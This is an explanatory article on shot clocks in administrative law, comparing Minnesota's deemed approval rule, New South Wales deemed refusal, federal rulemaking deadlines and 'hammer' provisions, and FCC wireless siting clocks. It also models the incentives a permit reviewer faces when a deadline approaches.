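# Shot clocks and deemed approval: what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline

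## How a reviewer's deadline works and what can follow when it is missed

In administrative law, a shot clock is a fixed period within which an official or agency must decide an application. The name comes from basketball, where a team must shoot within a set number of seconds. Legislatures have set shot clocks for zoning requests, building permits, state licences and wireless towers, among other things. Many of these laws also set a default outcome that applies if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. If the default is approval, the applicant gets the permit without anybody having granted it, which lawyers call deemed approval, "deemed granted" or tacit approval. If the default is refusal, they call it deemed refusal. About two dozen American states already had automatic approval statutes when Minnesota adopted one in 1995, according to a risk-management memo for municipalities,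 *The "60 Day Rule"* (2011).

Applicants need some protection of this kind because a reviewer can block a project by never making a decision. A developer who hears nothing for two years cannot build, just as if the council had turned her down. In one way she is worse off, because a refusal usually comes with reasons and is normally what a person appeals against, so without a decision there may be nothing to appeal. An older planning law in the Australian state of New South Wales let a disappointed applicant ask the council to review its own decision, but the state's Land and Environment Court held in *Hainbury v Campbelltown City Council* that the council was never obliged to determine such a request. A commentary on the case on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, concluded that councils could simply ignore these requests. Meanwhile, the time for appealing against the original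 decision, generally 12 months, kept running.

A general duty to act reasonably fast is hard to enforce. The Administrative Procedure Act requires American federal agencies to conclude a matter "within a reasonable time", and people harmed by a delay can sue. But the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 report mainly about the making of regulations, describes courts as deferential. Most of them weigh the length of the delay against the agency's other priorities and the interests at stake, and intervene only if the delay is "egregious". In one case a court declined to act on a delay of more than six years because the law had not clearly required the agency to take the step in question. Setting a fixed number of days removes most of the argument over what counts as reasonable.

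### The parts of a shot clock

Some event has to start the clock, and the choice of event matters. In New South Wales, the assessment period for a development application begins on the day the applicant pays the fee, which the applicant cannot do until the council sends an invoice. The council has 14 days to either send the invoice or reject the application as incomplete. Whealy, Whitney and Russell-Thomas, of the law firm Mills Oakley's planning team, report that some councils do neither, which leaves the application in "limbo". It has not been rejected but does not count as lodged, so the assessment period does not start and no right of appeal can arise. They call this conduct technically unlawful, and an applicant can ask the court to compel the council to issue the invoice.

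Most clocks start only when an application is complete, with everything the rules require. Otherwise a developer could file a rough sketch and wait for the deadline to pass. But the reviewer whom the clock is supposed to hurry usually also decides whether the application is complete, and can delay the start by saying it isn't. A common solution is to give the reviewer a few weeks to name what is missing, after which the reviewer can no longer use missing material to put off the deadline.

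Tolling means pausing the clock. A New South Wales council that asks for more information within 25 days of lodgement stops the assessment period until the applicant supplies the information or declines to. In an example from Whealy and colleagues, an application is lodged on 1 July 2024, the council asks for information on 20 July and receives it on 5 August, and the 16 days in between do not count. The days before 20 July still count. The whole period restarts only if the applicant makes more than a minor amendment to the project and the council accepts it. "Stop the clock" letters that councils send after the 25 days have no effect, but Whealy and colleagues say they often have to point this out to the council. Disputes over the count are common enough that the NSW Government's *Environmental Planning and Assessment Amendment (Development Coordination Authority) Regulation 2026* (2026),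 in force since 1 July 2026, requires councils to state how many days have elapsed when they pass on another authority's request for more information about a development application.

The drafter has to decide who may extend the deadline. If the reviewer can extend it alone, the real deadline is the end of the longer period. If the applicant has to agree, the extension is formally voluntary, but when a city asks for another month on day 58 of a 60-day period, the applicant may well suspect that refusing will lead to a denial.

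What counts as a decision must also be clear. In Minnesota, a planning commission's recommendation does not count. The League of Minnesota Cities warns its members that the city council itself must make the final decision within the 60 days.

The default, which comes last, can take effect automatically when the period ends or only when the applicant claims it. Under Queensland's planning act of 2009, the developer Beerwah Land sent the council a deemed approval notice, after which the law treated the council as having approved the application. The council responded with conditions that in effect refused most of the lots, especially those closest to a poultry farm. According to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, the court found that a council could not use conditions to turn a deemed approval into a refusal. But the court also found that its own broad power to deal with non-compliance applied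 where a council had failed to decide, so the developer's approval was less secure than it looked.

### What can follow a missed deadline

A legislature that has settled on 60 days still has to choose what day 61 brings. The options in use are:

- Nothing automatic. Congress has declared that officials "should" process applications for immigration benefits within 180 days, and no penalty follows if they take longer.
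- A refund of the application fee, which Pennsylvania offers on some state permits.
- A court order. A federal judge can order an American agency to decide but cannot dictate what it decides.
- Damages, which landowners in California have sought over delayed permits.
- Deemed refusal. In New South Wales, 40 days of silence on an ordinary development application counts as a refusal, and the applicant can go to court.
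- Deemed approval. In Minnesota, a zoning request that the city has not denied within 60 days is approved.

Two laws with the same deadline can therefore have very different results for the applicant when the reviewer misses it. An applicant who gets a refund is still waiting for a decision, while one who gets a court order will receive a decision, though it may well be a denial.

Congress's deadlines for federal regulations are further evidence that the deadline and the default are separate choices. Congress often just orders an agency to issue a rule within, say, 12 months, and if the agency is late, somebody has to sue. Sometimes it adds a hammer provision, which sets a specific consequence for lateness, and these consequences have varied considerably. A 1984 hazardous waste law made certain disposal methods illegal if the agency had not regulated them in time. A 1990 food labelling law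 made the agency's own draft rules final if it had not finished them within 24 months. Another statute withheld part of the responsible offices' budget.

The Congressional Research Service cites several studies in which agencies missed their statutory deadlines much more often than they met them, although rules with a deadline still came out a few months sooner on average. Hammers, which set a consequence for missing the deadline, appear to work better. But one case study found that an agency facing a hammer neglected other duties, passed decisions down to lower-level staff and arguably did not have time to resolve some of the scientific issues. This is only one case, and regulating an entire industry is a much bigger job than issuing a permit for one building. It is still worth checking permit offices for the same problems, since a clerk with ten files and one hard deadline is also tempted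 to neglect the other files.

### Minnesota's 60-day rule

The central provision of the Minnesota Legislature's *Time Deadline for Agency Action* (2025), section 15.99 of the state's statutes, is that "failure of an agency to deny a request within 60 days is approval". The law applies to cities, counties, towns and state agencies, and covers written requests about zoning, septic systems, watershed and soil conservation review, and the expansion of the metropolitan urban service area. Griffin (2022) explains in *"60-Day Rule" Deadline for Certain Agency Actions*, a guide written for the state's House of Representatives, that the law does not cover building permits or the subdivision of land.

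Suppose a business owner asks a city for a zoning permit to run a car wash. The dates in this calendar are invented, but the rules come from the statute.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The owner files the request but leaves out a drainage plan that the city's ordinance requires | If the city sends no notice, the 60 days run from here and end on 1 May |
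| 16 March | The city writes to her that the drainage plan is missing | The first clock ends, and the 14 days already used no longer count |
| 2 April | She files the complete application, with the fee | A new 60 days begin and end on 1 June |
| 26 May | The city writes that it needs up to 60 more days, and gives its reasons | The end moves to 31 July |
| 20 July | The council votes to deny, and its members state their reasons on the record | The city has met the deadline |
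| 27 July | At its next meeting the council adopts written reasons and sends them to her | None |
| 31 July | The last day. Had the council not denied the request by now, the owner would have her permit | The default takes effect |

The most important step is the letter of 16 March, which must tell the applicant what is missing. The city has 15 business days from receipt of the application to send it, in this case until 23 March. Under the statute's wording, the 60 days start over "only if" the city does this in time. A city that notices the missing plan on 24 March is too late to restart the clock and has until 1 May to decide or extend, whether or not it receives the plan. In the article *Land Use Decisions*, Burkett, an attorney at the insurance trust of the League of Minnesota Cities, therefore urges city officials to check applications as they come in.

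The extension is easier for the city. It must send the letter after the clock for the complete application has started and before the first 60 days are over, and it must give reasons and an expected length. Griffin cites *American Tower v. City of Grant*, a 2001 Minnesota Supreme Court decision, for the point that a city needs no extenuating circumstances and may extend simply because it wants more time. Anything beyond the second 60 days requires the applicant's agreement. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Zoning Guide for Cities* includes form letters for extending and restarting the period, so both are evidently routine. In the car wash example, the restart and extension together give the city 151 days from the first filing without the owner's consent, including 17 days spent waiting for the drainage plan.

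Two other things can extend the deadline. If a state or federal law or a court order requires a process that the city cannot finish within 60 days, such as an environmental review, the deadline becomes 60 days after that process ends. If another government agency has to approve the project first, the city gets 60 days from that approval. The statute has no general provision for pausing the clock, so a question from city staff in week six does not stop it. A moratorium on development that the city adopts after the applicant has filed does not stop it either.

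State law generally requires a public hearing before a city council grants a conditional use permit or rezones land. Burkett notes that cities often have to build the record for later court review while the deadline approaches. Neighbours' opposition alone is not a valid ground for denial, so a council that wants to deny an application has to find facts that support the denial.

Under the statute, a failed motion to approve a request counts as a denial, as long as the members who voted against it state their reasons on the record. Without this rule, a request might be approved by default after a three-to-three council vote, because nobody voted to deny it.

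The section of the statute that makes approval automatic when the council misses its deadline to decide also requires the council to give the applicant written reasons before that deadline. But in *Johnson v. Cook County* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a late written statement does not turn a denial into an approval. It relied on an earlier case in which the city had stated its reasons on the record in time. In that case, the court had read the written statement as a "directory" requirement, a duty whose breach does not lead to automatic approval.

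When an agency misses its deadline, automatic approval covers only what other law gives the agency authority to approve. Griffin cites *Breza v. City of Minnetrista* (2006) for this limit.

### Deemed refusal in New South Wales

When a Sydney council misses its deadline, the developer gets a right to sue rather than a permit. The Land and Environment Court of NSW lists the periods after which the law treats an undecided application as refused: 40 days for ordinary development, 60 for projects that also need certain other state approvals or are likely to have a significant impact (a quarry or a marina, for example), and 90 for projects of state significance. Whealy and colleagues describe these as calendar days, although an article from another law firm is headlined *Deemed Refusal After 40 Business Days* (Min, 2026).

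The deemed refusal is a legal fiction that lets the applicant appeal. From day 41, she may take the application to the Land and Environment Court, although the council can continue its assessment and still approve the project on day 70. The court does much more than an American judge who orders an agency to decide faster. Min describes it as stepping into the council's role. It considers the application afresh on its planning merits, with expert reports, after a conciliation that the parties must attend. The applicant does not need to prove that the council was slow or at fault, but she has to pay for a lawsuit that she may lose. Someone will still have examined the quarry proposal before digging starts, which a Minnesota default does not guarantee.

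The applicant also has to identify the correct review period. In *Artmade Architectural v Central Coast Council*, a 2025 case reported by Mondaq, an applicant treated its project as ordinary development and appealed before 60 days had passed. The court held that the work needed a water approval, so the 60-day period applied regardless of what the applicant had put on the form.

Until recently, an applicant in New South Wales generally had six months from the deemed refusal to appeal, even if the council had still not decided. Mondaq reports that, under an earlier version of the rules, an architecture firm lodged an application with Liverpool Council in October 2015 and appealed a year later, when the council had still not decided. The council asked the court to dismiss the appeal as out of time. Since 21 March 2026, the right to appeal has lasted until the council decides. The NSW Department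 of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure's *Summary of planning system reform proclamations, effect, savings and transitional provisions* (2026) says the change also revives appeal rights that had already expired.

The same planning act now sets different consequences for missing other deadlines. State authorities that advise on a development application have 28 days to respond, but the council may still consider late advice. The NSW Parliament's *Environmental Planning and Assessment Amendment (Planning System Reforms) Bill 2025* (2025) also lets the government set a response period for certificates that vary a standard in the fast-track building pathway. If there is no response within that period, the certificate is treated as issued in the form the applicant asked for.

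The council has 14 calendar days to decide on small changes to an existing permit that have no environmental impact. After that, it must still decide but "must not refuse". The planning department calls this a deemed approval mechanism in *Planning System Reforms (PSR)* (2026), a set of answers for councils and applicants. The label slightly overstates the effect, because the applicant still has to wait for the council to issue the approval, and the council can attach conditions as long as they do not defeat the purpose of the change. Nothing stops the 14-day clock, including a request for more information. The department advises that the council can refuse the application if critical information does not arrive.

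## What theory predicts when silence counts as approval

In a state where silence counts as approval, a planner reaches the last day of the review period with an unfinished file. She can approve the project, deny it, ask the applicant for more time, or do nothing and let the permit take effect. (In Minnesota the city council would have to vote, but a single reviewer keeps the example simple.) Her best choice depends on how likely the project is to do harm and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

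Let *p* be the probability that the project is harmful, judged on what the reviewer has read so far. Approving a harmful project causes a loss of *H*, and refusing a sound one causes a loss of *S*. A denial may also take work, mainly writing reasons that will hold up in court, which adds a loss of *R*. *T* is the loss from taking extra time, including the further review. The expected loss of a choice is the probability that it is a mistake times the loss from that mistake, plus the loss from any work involved.

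In this hypothetical example, the project has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Approving a harmful project causes a loss of 100, and refusing a sound one causes a loss of 20.

| Choice | Expected loss | If denial needs no reasons | If reasons cost 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | p × H | 20 | 20 |
| Let the clock run out | p × H | 20 | 20 |
| Deny | (1 − p) × S + R | 16 | 22 |
| Take more time, then decide correctly | T + p × R | T | T + 1.2 |

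If the planner cannot get more time and need not give reasons, she denies the application, even though she has found nothing wrong with it and it is four times as likely to be sound as harmful. If she has to give written reasons, she lets the deadline pass and the applicant gets the permit.

Denial and lapse carry the same expected loss when the probability of harm is (S + R) / (H + S). This break-even probability is 20/120, or 1/6, if the planner need not give reasons, and 26/120, or about 0.217, if she must. She denies above it and stays silent below it. A duty to give reasons therefore saves an unread application from denial only if its probability of harm lies between those two values, and some of the projects saved will be harmful. The protection also disappears if she can paste a stock paragraph into every denial. If that lowers the burden of giving reasons from 6 to 1, the expected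 loss from denial falls to 17 and she denies again.

Extra time is worth a lot to the reviewer. If it would settle the question, she should accept a cost of up to 16 for it if she has no duty to give reasons, and up to 18.8 if she does. Extra time is worth less if she expects to still be unsure at the end.

Approval and lapse have the same expected loss in the table because both end with a permit, but the reviewer may prefer one of them. An explicit approval lets her attach conditions that reduce the harm. A lapse means she doesn't have to sign the permit, but her superiors may ask why she missed the deadline.

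The reviewer's choice depends on the consequences she feels herself. If nobody blames her for refusing a sound project, *S* might feel like 5, and she would deny anything with more than about a 5 per cent chance of harm. But a refused developer can appeal, while the neighbours may not notice a mistaken permit for years. If *H* feels like 50 as a result, the break-even chance of harm rises to about 29 per cent, and she lets the same application through.

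### What the applicant will agree to

Suppose the permit is worth 50 to the applicant and she loses 10 if the decision is delayed. She and the planner both think a full review has a 0.8 chance of finding the project sound. Consenting to an extension is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30 to her. A denial is worth nothing to her, so she consents if she expects one today without an extension. The legislature may have written the deadline to protect her, but she will give it up under threat of denial, and the city will record an extension by consent and no missed deadline.

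However, she will consent only if she believes the threat. If withholding consent leads to a denial with probability *q*, it is worth 50 × (1 − *q*) to her, which is more than the 30 she gets by consenting as long as *q* is below 0.4. A planner who must spend 6 on giving reasons for a denial would rather let the clock run out, and an applicant who knows this should refuse and wait for the deadline. A good chance of winning an appeal also makes her less willing to consent.

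Applicants often know more about their projects than the planner. An applicant who is certain that her project is sound values an extension at 40. One who knows that a full review will uncover a fatal flaw expects to lose 10 by agreeing to an extension, so she never agrees. The planner may therefore take a refusal to extend as a bad sign and raise her estimate of *p*, which makes a denial more likely. This hurts an honest applicant who cannot wait, perhaps because her loan offer is about to expire.

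Applicants also choose what to apply for, so *p* itself can change with the rules. *Application Costs and the Design of Licensing Procedures* (von Wangenheim 2001) starts from an inspection game. The applicant submits either a lawful plan or a more profitable unlawful one, and the official either approves it unread or investigates. Neither can settle on one choice. If nearly all plans were lawful, the official would stop checking, and applicants would start to cheat. If she checked everything, applicants would stop cheating, and her checks would be wasted. In equilibrium, the share of unlawful plans equals the cost of an investigation divided by the official's penalty for approving an unlawful plan. If those are 10 and 100, one plan in ten is unlawful. A deadline that leaves officials too little time to check as often as the equilibrium requires will therefore attract more unlawful plans.

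Von Wangenheim then extends the model so that citizens can choose not to apply, officials can deny applications without investigating, and applications wait in a queue. Many German states had limited the time for deciding applications, hoping to encourage building and investment. But a faster procedure makes applying more attractive, so more people apply and the queue grows. Waiting times rise steeply as an office nears its capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, the average wait before a review starts is four times the length of an average review when the office is busy 80 per cent of the time, and nine times when it is busy 90 per cent of the time. Von Wangenheim concludes that the side effects of acceleration may outweigh what applicants save.

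### Six predictions

Permit records can test the following predictions, all of which come from the choices above.

- Reviewers decide faster, but mainly on applications that they want to deny. If a project has only a 0.05 chance of harm, approving it costs the planner 5 and so does leaving it in the pile, so deemed approval gives her no reason to hurry. Under deemed refusal, silence would cost 19, and she would gain 14 by signing in time. The applicant with the sound project still benefits from deemed approval, because she knows the latest date on which she will have her permit.
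- Decisions bunch just before the deadline. Waiting costs the reviewer little until the last day, and useful information may still arrive. Under deemed approval, denials should bunch more than approvals, since a reviewer who favours a project can let the clock approve it.
- Errors increase in both directions. A busy office will let unread applications for garden sheds turn into permits and will deny unread applications for quarries. With the numbers in the table, one in five permits granted by lapse would be harmful, and four in five denials would hit a sound project.
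- Some denials are rushed. They should be most common where reasons are cheap to write and the possible harm is large. If many of the refused applicants later succeed with much the same project, the reviewer probably needed time more than she needed a different project. Texas's tighter deadline for subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots, allows a test of this.
- Reviewers find more applications incomplete. A letter naming a missing document costs far less than any of the losses in the table and can restart the clock. These letters should cluster at the end of the period for sending them. Official processing times, which usually start with the complete application, may fall even if the wait from the first filing stays the same.
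- Applications without a clock wait longer. If the office has no additional staff, hours spent on the urgent files come from the others, and good statistics for one type of permit may hide worse ones elsewhere.

Several of these results can also occur when nobody is acting strategically. Ordinary procrastination also produces bunching. A city may find more applications incomplete because developers have started to file earlier and less carefully. So it helps to compare similar offices with and without a clock, or the same office before and after a change in the law.

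### Deadlines for federal rules

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) offers a theory of deadlines on federal agencies, along with data. In the theory, Congress wants a policy close to its own preferences, an agency is supposed to produce it, and a court can enforce the terms. Congress decides whether to delegate the work, how much freedom to give the agency over the content, which procedures to require, and how much the courts should enforce. It delegates because the agency knows more about the subject, and for the same reason it can rarely dictate the content, but it can still control the method and the timing. Because agencies have limited resources, a deadline shifts resources to actions that have one from actions that don't, which is also the last of the six predictions for permit offices.

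The data cover rulemaking from the late 1980s to 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's figures from the study, about 8 per cent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and the average rulemaking took 511 days. A deadline shortened rulemaking by around 100 days on average, although the effect was small at many agencies. Agencies met the deadline in only 27 per cent of cases. On average they finished 386 days after it, or 508 days for significant actions, according to figures from the same study in Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025).

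Most of these deadlines have no automatic consequence, so an agency loses little by missing them. Given the planner's arithmetic, a modest gain in speed and frequent lateness are roughly what we would expect from such deadlines. These results are therefore poor evidence about deemed approval, under which a reviewer who misses the deadline loses the chance to decide.

Deadlines may not account for all of the 100 days either. Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to put deadlines on the more important actions and that most deadlines fall on a handful of agencies. Agencies differ widely in speed even without deadlines. The Department of Agriculture averaged 400 days for a rule and the Department of Health and Human Services averaged 817. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses laws from 1995 to 2014, argues that a party that controls both Congress and the presidency has the strongest reason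 to hurry, because it wants to lock in its policies before it loses power. Under such a government, some rules might have come out sooner even without a deadline.

Agencies working under deadlines also made more use of interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. Many courts excuse an agency that skips required procedures because of a statutory deadline, and some review the substance less closely. Gersen and O'Connell point out that this leniency may tempt agencies to use deadlines to avoid public comment. In other situations, however, deadlines make it easier to challenge an agency in court and more likely that the agency loses.

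Gersen and O'Connell warn that deadlines may lower the quality of decisions, which is harder to measure than speed. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews several attempts to measure quality. In one, Shapiro and Morrall scored about a decade of the Environmental Protection Agency's analyses of its own rules, giving credit, for example, for discussing all the alternatives. The scores were higher when the agency had more time to analyse a rule and the White House had more time to review it. A thorough discussion of alternatives does not guarantee a good rule, but the result is consistent with Gersen and O'Connell's prediction, as is research on drug approvals that Porat cites.

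Whether a deadline is worth these drawbacks depends on why the reviewer is slow. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) study the timing of legislation and regulation in general, which affects who gains or loses because it determines when a law's benefits and burdens arrive. They argue that timing rules should reduce "deliberative pathologies", or failures in how a body deliberates, and agency problems, in which representatives put their own interests ahead of those of the people they represent. A deadline can address an agency problem by forcing a vote when a council sits on an application to avoid an unpopular decision, but it doesn't give more time to a planner who is slow because she has 200 files and no assistant.

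Wu makes a similar distinction for penalties on late federal agencies. They work best if Congress suspects the agency of shirking, and if either the agency has enough resources or Congress accepts that other work will suffer. By Wu's account, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required agencies to write more than 400 rules within a year, and by May 2023 they had written 224. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) studied rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012. They treat lateness as a management problem in which agencies choose what to finish according to what is politically feasible and what they have the capacity to do. Kim (2021), in *Missed Statutory Deadlines and Missed Agency Resources*, argues that courts should be able to decline to enforce deadlines against agencies that lack resources, because enforcement takes effort away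 from more urgent problems and produces hasty, ineffective rules.

### Hammers

A hammer gives a federal agency a much stronger reason to meet its deadline. In *Statutory Hammers* (2026), Lipton, who works on financial regulation at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argues that a hammer also changes what an industry can gain by suing, if missing the deadline triggers a rule that Congress has chosen. Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act.

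The act set strict mortgage standards, including a duty for lenders to check whether borrowers could repay. Many would take effect automatically unless the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Since the bureau could depart from the standards, lenders had good reason to send it evidence. They warned, for example, that the proposed treatment of upfront charges would make small loans scarcer or more expensive. The bureau refused to exempt small loans completely but revised their limits. Lipton reports that no lawsuits followed and that mortgage industry groups later urged the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

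Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit the debit card fees that merchants pay to an amount "reasonable and proportional" to cost, but set no cap to apply until the Federal Reserve acted. The Federal Reserve first proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, then in 2011 settled on 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase. Lipton suggests that it may have raised the cap because it feared a lawsuit by the banks, which had nothing to lose, since a win would have left fees unlimited. A federal court in North Dakota struck down the rule in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

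The comparison is less clear-cut than Lipton makes it. Merchants who wanted a lower cap brought the lawsuits he describes over the debit-card rule, even though striking down the rule could have left them with no cap at all. His account of the incentives may explain why the Federal Reserve was cautious, but it does not explain these lawsuits. Two cases are also too few to show how much of the difference was due to the default.

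Magill's 1995 study of the food labelling law also supports hammers. It found that the hammer put the subject at or near the top of the Food and Drug Administration's agenda and strengthened the agency at every stage of the rulemaking. The agency habitually missed deadlines but substantially met this one. Lipton adds that without a hammer, a court that strikes down a rule may appear only to preserve the status quo, although Congress wanted to change it. With a hammer, the court has to choose between the agency's rule and the one that Congress wrote.

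Magill's study also found neglected duties and rushed science, and Lipton concedes that hammers can take resources from other work and impose an inflexible timetable. It is also hard to write a default that can operate by itself. Lipton imagines that Congress could have set a default cap on debit cards of 10 per cent per transaction, but a few sentences later he calls it a 10-cent cap. On a 50-dollar purchase, the cap would be 5 dollars under the first version and 10 cents under the second. Wu argues more generally that Congress might have written the rule itself if it had known what the rule should contain. Lipton answers that a rough default is enough because the agency can improve on it.

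Wu would rather reward punctual agencies, for instance by limiting court review of rules issued on time. This suits understaffed agencies, because preparing for lawsuits takes up much of their effort. It also makes bad rules more likely to survive, and Wu advises against it where Congress and the agency want very different things.

Lipton's argument depends on lenders disliking the default. They gave the bureau information because the strict standards would apply if it issued no rule. A developer whose permit is granted when the deadline passes benefits from the default. Unless she fears a denial, she has no reason to answer the planner's questions quickly, and a slow answer may help her if questions do not stop the clock. Under deemed refusal, she would have a reason to answer at once.

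## The rulemaking record on wireless towers and antennas

In the United States, local permit offices that miss a deadline on wireless towers and antennas face different defaults, set by Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), depending on the request. A phone company that asks to swap the antennas on an existing tower and hears nothing for 60 days can claim its permit. If it asks instead to attach a small antenna to an existing street light, 60 days of silence gives it a strong case in court but no permit.

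### From a "reasonable period" to a number of days

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let state and local governments decide where towers could go, within limits. They must act on a request "within a reasonable period of time", and they may not prohibit wireless service, either outright or in effect. After a refusal or a failure to act, the applicant has 30 days to sue. But Congress did not define a reasonable period, so a company that had heard nothing for five months could not be sure that the government had failed to act yet.

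In 2009, the FCC gave local governments 90 days to decide on a collocation, which puts new equipment on an existing structure, and 150 days for other sites, according to the background section of its *Build America* (2025), a proposal to revise the wireless rules again. Missing the deadline counts as a failure to act, unless the local government can show that it reasonably needed longer. The company still has to sue over a failure to act.

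Congress went further in 2012 for minor changes to existing sites. Under section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a request to add, remove or replace equipment on an existing tower or base station, as long as the work does not substantially change the structure's dimensions. The FCC's 2014 order gave local governments 60 days to approve these requests and deemed a request granted if they missed the deadline. The grant takes effect when the applicant notifies the local government in writing that the deadline has passed. A city that thinks the project never qualified then has to challenge the grant in court itself.

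It can be hard to tell whether a project qualifies. A change is substantial if, for example, it exceeds set limits on height, requires digging outside the site or defeats the site's "concealment elements". The FCC gives the example of a tower disguised as a pine tree. A cable on the outside would probably not spoil the disguise, but a change of colour might. A city has 60 days to decide whether a project qualifies.

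In 2018 the FCC set deadlines for reviewing small cells, the compact antennas that carriers install in large numbers on poles and buildings. Cities have 60 days to act on a request to put one on an existing structure and 90 days if it needs a new structure. The FCC also made missing the deadline more serious by treating it as both a failure to act and, presumptively, an unlawful prohibition of service. It wrote that "there may be merit" in deeming these requests granted but declined to do so because it expected cities to either issue the permits or lose quickly in court.

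| Rule | What it covers | Days | If the local government is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 Act | Wireless sites generally | "Reasonable period" | The applicant may sue |
| 2009 ruling | Collocations; other sites | 90; 150 | Presumed failure to act, and the applicant may sue |
| 2012 Act and 2014 order | Minor changes to existing sites | 60 | Deemed granted once the applicant gives notice |
| 2018 order | Small cells on existing structures; on new ones | 60; 90 | Presumed failure to act and presumed prohibition of service, and the applicant may sue |

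The FCC has also tried a default between these two. Since 2007, if a local authority misses the deadline to decide on a new cable company's franchise, the company gets an interim franchise and can start serving customers while the authority decides. The deadline is 90 days if the company already has access to the streets and 180 days if it doesn't. In 2006, the FCC itself deadlocked on a phone company's petition for relief from regulation, and the petition took effect by default.

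### Why the rules survived in court

Local governments argued that the FCC had no power to define "reasonable period" as a specific number of days, because the 1996 Act preserves their authority over siting. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even where the ambiguity concerns the agency's own powers. The ruling left in place an appeals court decision upholding the FCC's 90-day and 150-day periods.

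The Supreme Court abandoned this kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Court said that earlier decisions based on such deference still stand, so the existing clocks are fairly safe. A new clock will have to rest on what a court considers the best reading of the law.

The 2014 order also raised a constitutional problem. The federal government may not order states to carry out a federal programme, and Montgomery County, Maryland, and other local governments argued that deemed approval did so. In *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), the Fourth Circuit disagreed, because federal law itself authorises the work and the local government does not have to do anything. The default also fits section 6409(a) unusually well, since Congress had already required local governments to approve qualifying requests. A local government that misses the deadline loses only the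 chance to check whether a request qualifies.

In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FCC's 2018 shot clocks and fee limits. It also upheld the FCC's decision not to deem small-cell requests granted when a reviewer misses the deadline. The court found that the FCC had reasonably explained that the new clocks would reduce the delays common under the old ones, so it did not have to adopt deemed approval as well.

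### What a missed deadline brings in practice

A company that sues over a missed deadline can still wait a long time for its permit. In *New Cingular Wireless v. Town of Colonie* (2022), a federal court in New York ordered the town to approve AT&T's small cell immediately and issue all the permits. In *GTE Mobilnet v. City of Berkeley* (2023), a court in California also found that the city had missed its deadline without a good reason. But it denied Verizon an injunction for the time being and put off deciding on a remedy until it had resolved another claim. The FCC had said in 2018 that it expected courts to order permits in most such cases, but it left the remedy to the courts.

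The case closest to a rushed denial is *Extenet Systems v. City of Cambridge* (2020). The company and the Massachusetts city had agreed to extend the review period, and on its last day the city denied the application as incomplete. Extenet argued that the city should have told it about the missing material much earlier. The court held that a city that gives no such notice within ten days loses only its right to pause the clock without the applicant's agreement. It can still deny the application on the last day because of the missing material, so Cambridge had met its deadline. One case does not show how often this happens. The FCC apparently did not know in 2025, when its proposal asked how often local governments report missing documents close to the end of the clock.

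A local government may approve a project on time and later halt it. ACA Connects, a trade group for smaller cable and internet companies, told the FCC about a member that had nearly finished a multi-million-dollar fibre upgrade when a local government ordered it to stop and apply for a new permit under revised technical standards. The company won in court after months of delay and considerable expense. The original permit would still count as a success in statistics on decision times. The FCC has since asked whether a city that revokes a permit should get a fresh review period for the new application, and whether this should depend on who made the mistake.

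### Three proposals and where they stand in December 2026

The FCC's proposal on wireless sites, adopted on 30 September 2025, is more tentative about deemed approval than some coverage suggests. The proposed rule text mainly defines concealment and the conditions that a city may enforce under section 6409(a). The FCC also asks whether the other shot clocks are preventing unreasonable delay, whether to reconsider a deemed grant for them, and what the legal basis for one would be. The comment period closed in January 2026. In August, Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026) reported that the agency was projecting 2 November as the effective date of final rules.

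The FCC seems to have missed that date. The October issue of the National Law Review's monthly digest, *FCC Download* (2026), opens with environmental reviews and emergency calls, and the November issue opens with drones and spectrum auctions. Neither introduction mentions a siting order. *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) highlights December votes on satellites and the ownership of broadcasters. Adoption of the wireless rule is therefore unconfirmed as of early December 2026, and the rule is probably still pending. A final rule might clarify section 6409(a) without changing the default for other sites.

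The FCC's *Build America* (2026), adopted on 25 June, proposes a 120-day clock for wired networks. The clock would cover every authorisation a company needs to use a particular public right-of-way, such as a street, and would start with the first application. If a local government had not decided on all of them by day 120, the FCC would presume that the local government had effectively prohibited service, which section 253 of the Communications Act forbids. The local government could rebut the presumption. The FCC asks what should happen if a company applies for the right-of-way agreement on day 1 and for the excavation permit on day 118.

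This default would be weak even compared with rules that leave the company to sue in court. The company could petition the FCC to override the city's procedures, but section 253 does not expressly let the FCC order a city to issue a permit. If the city has neglected the file and no written rule caused the delay, the FCC may have nothing to override. Appeals courts disagree about whether companies can enforce section 253 themselves. The FCC declined "at this time" to propose deemed approval, partly because many local governments already decide within 120 days. It may reconsider if it receives evidence that a stronger remedy is necessary and someone identifies the legal authority for it. Comments were due on 21 September and replies on 5 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026). The proposal is still pending.

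Congress could supply the missing authority. H.R. 2289, a bill by the Georgia Republican Buddy Carter, would write the 60-, 90- and 150-day wireless clocks into the statute and add deemed approval to all of them. Its terms, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026), answer several of the tactics that the theory predicts:

- A notice that something is missing must cite the published rule that requires it. A later notice cannot add items that the city left out of the earlier one.
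- The deadline covers all the related permits together, and a moratorium does not pause it.
- The city and the applicant can pause the clock by agreement only once, for at most 30 days.
- A denial must be in writing, rest on substantial evidence and reach the applicant on the day of the decision.

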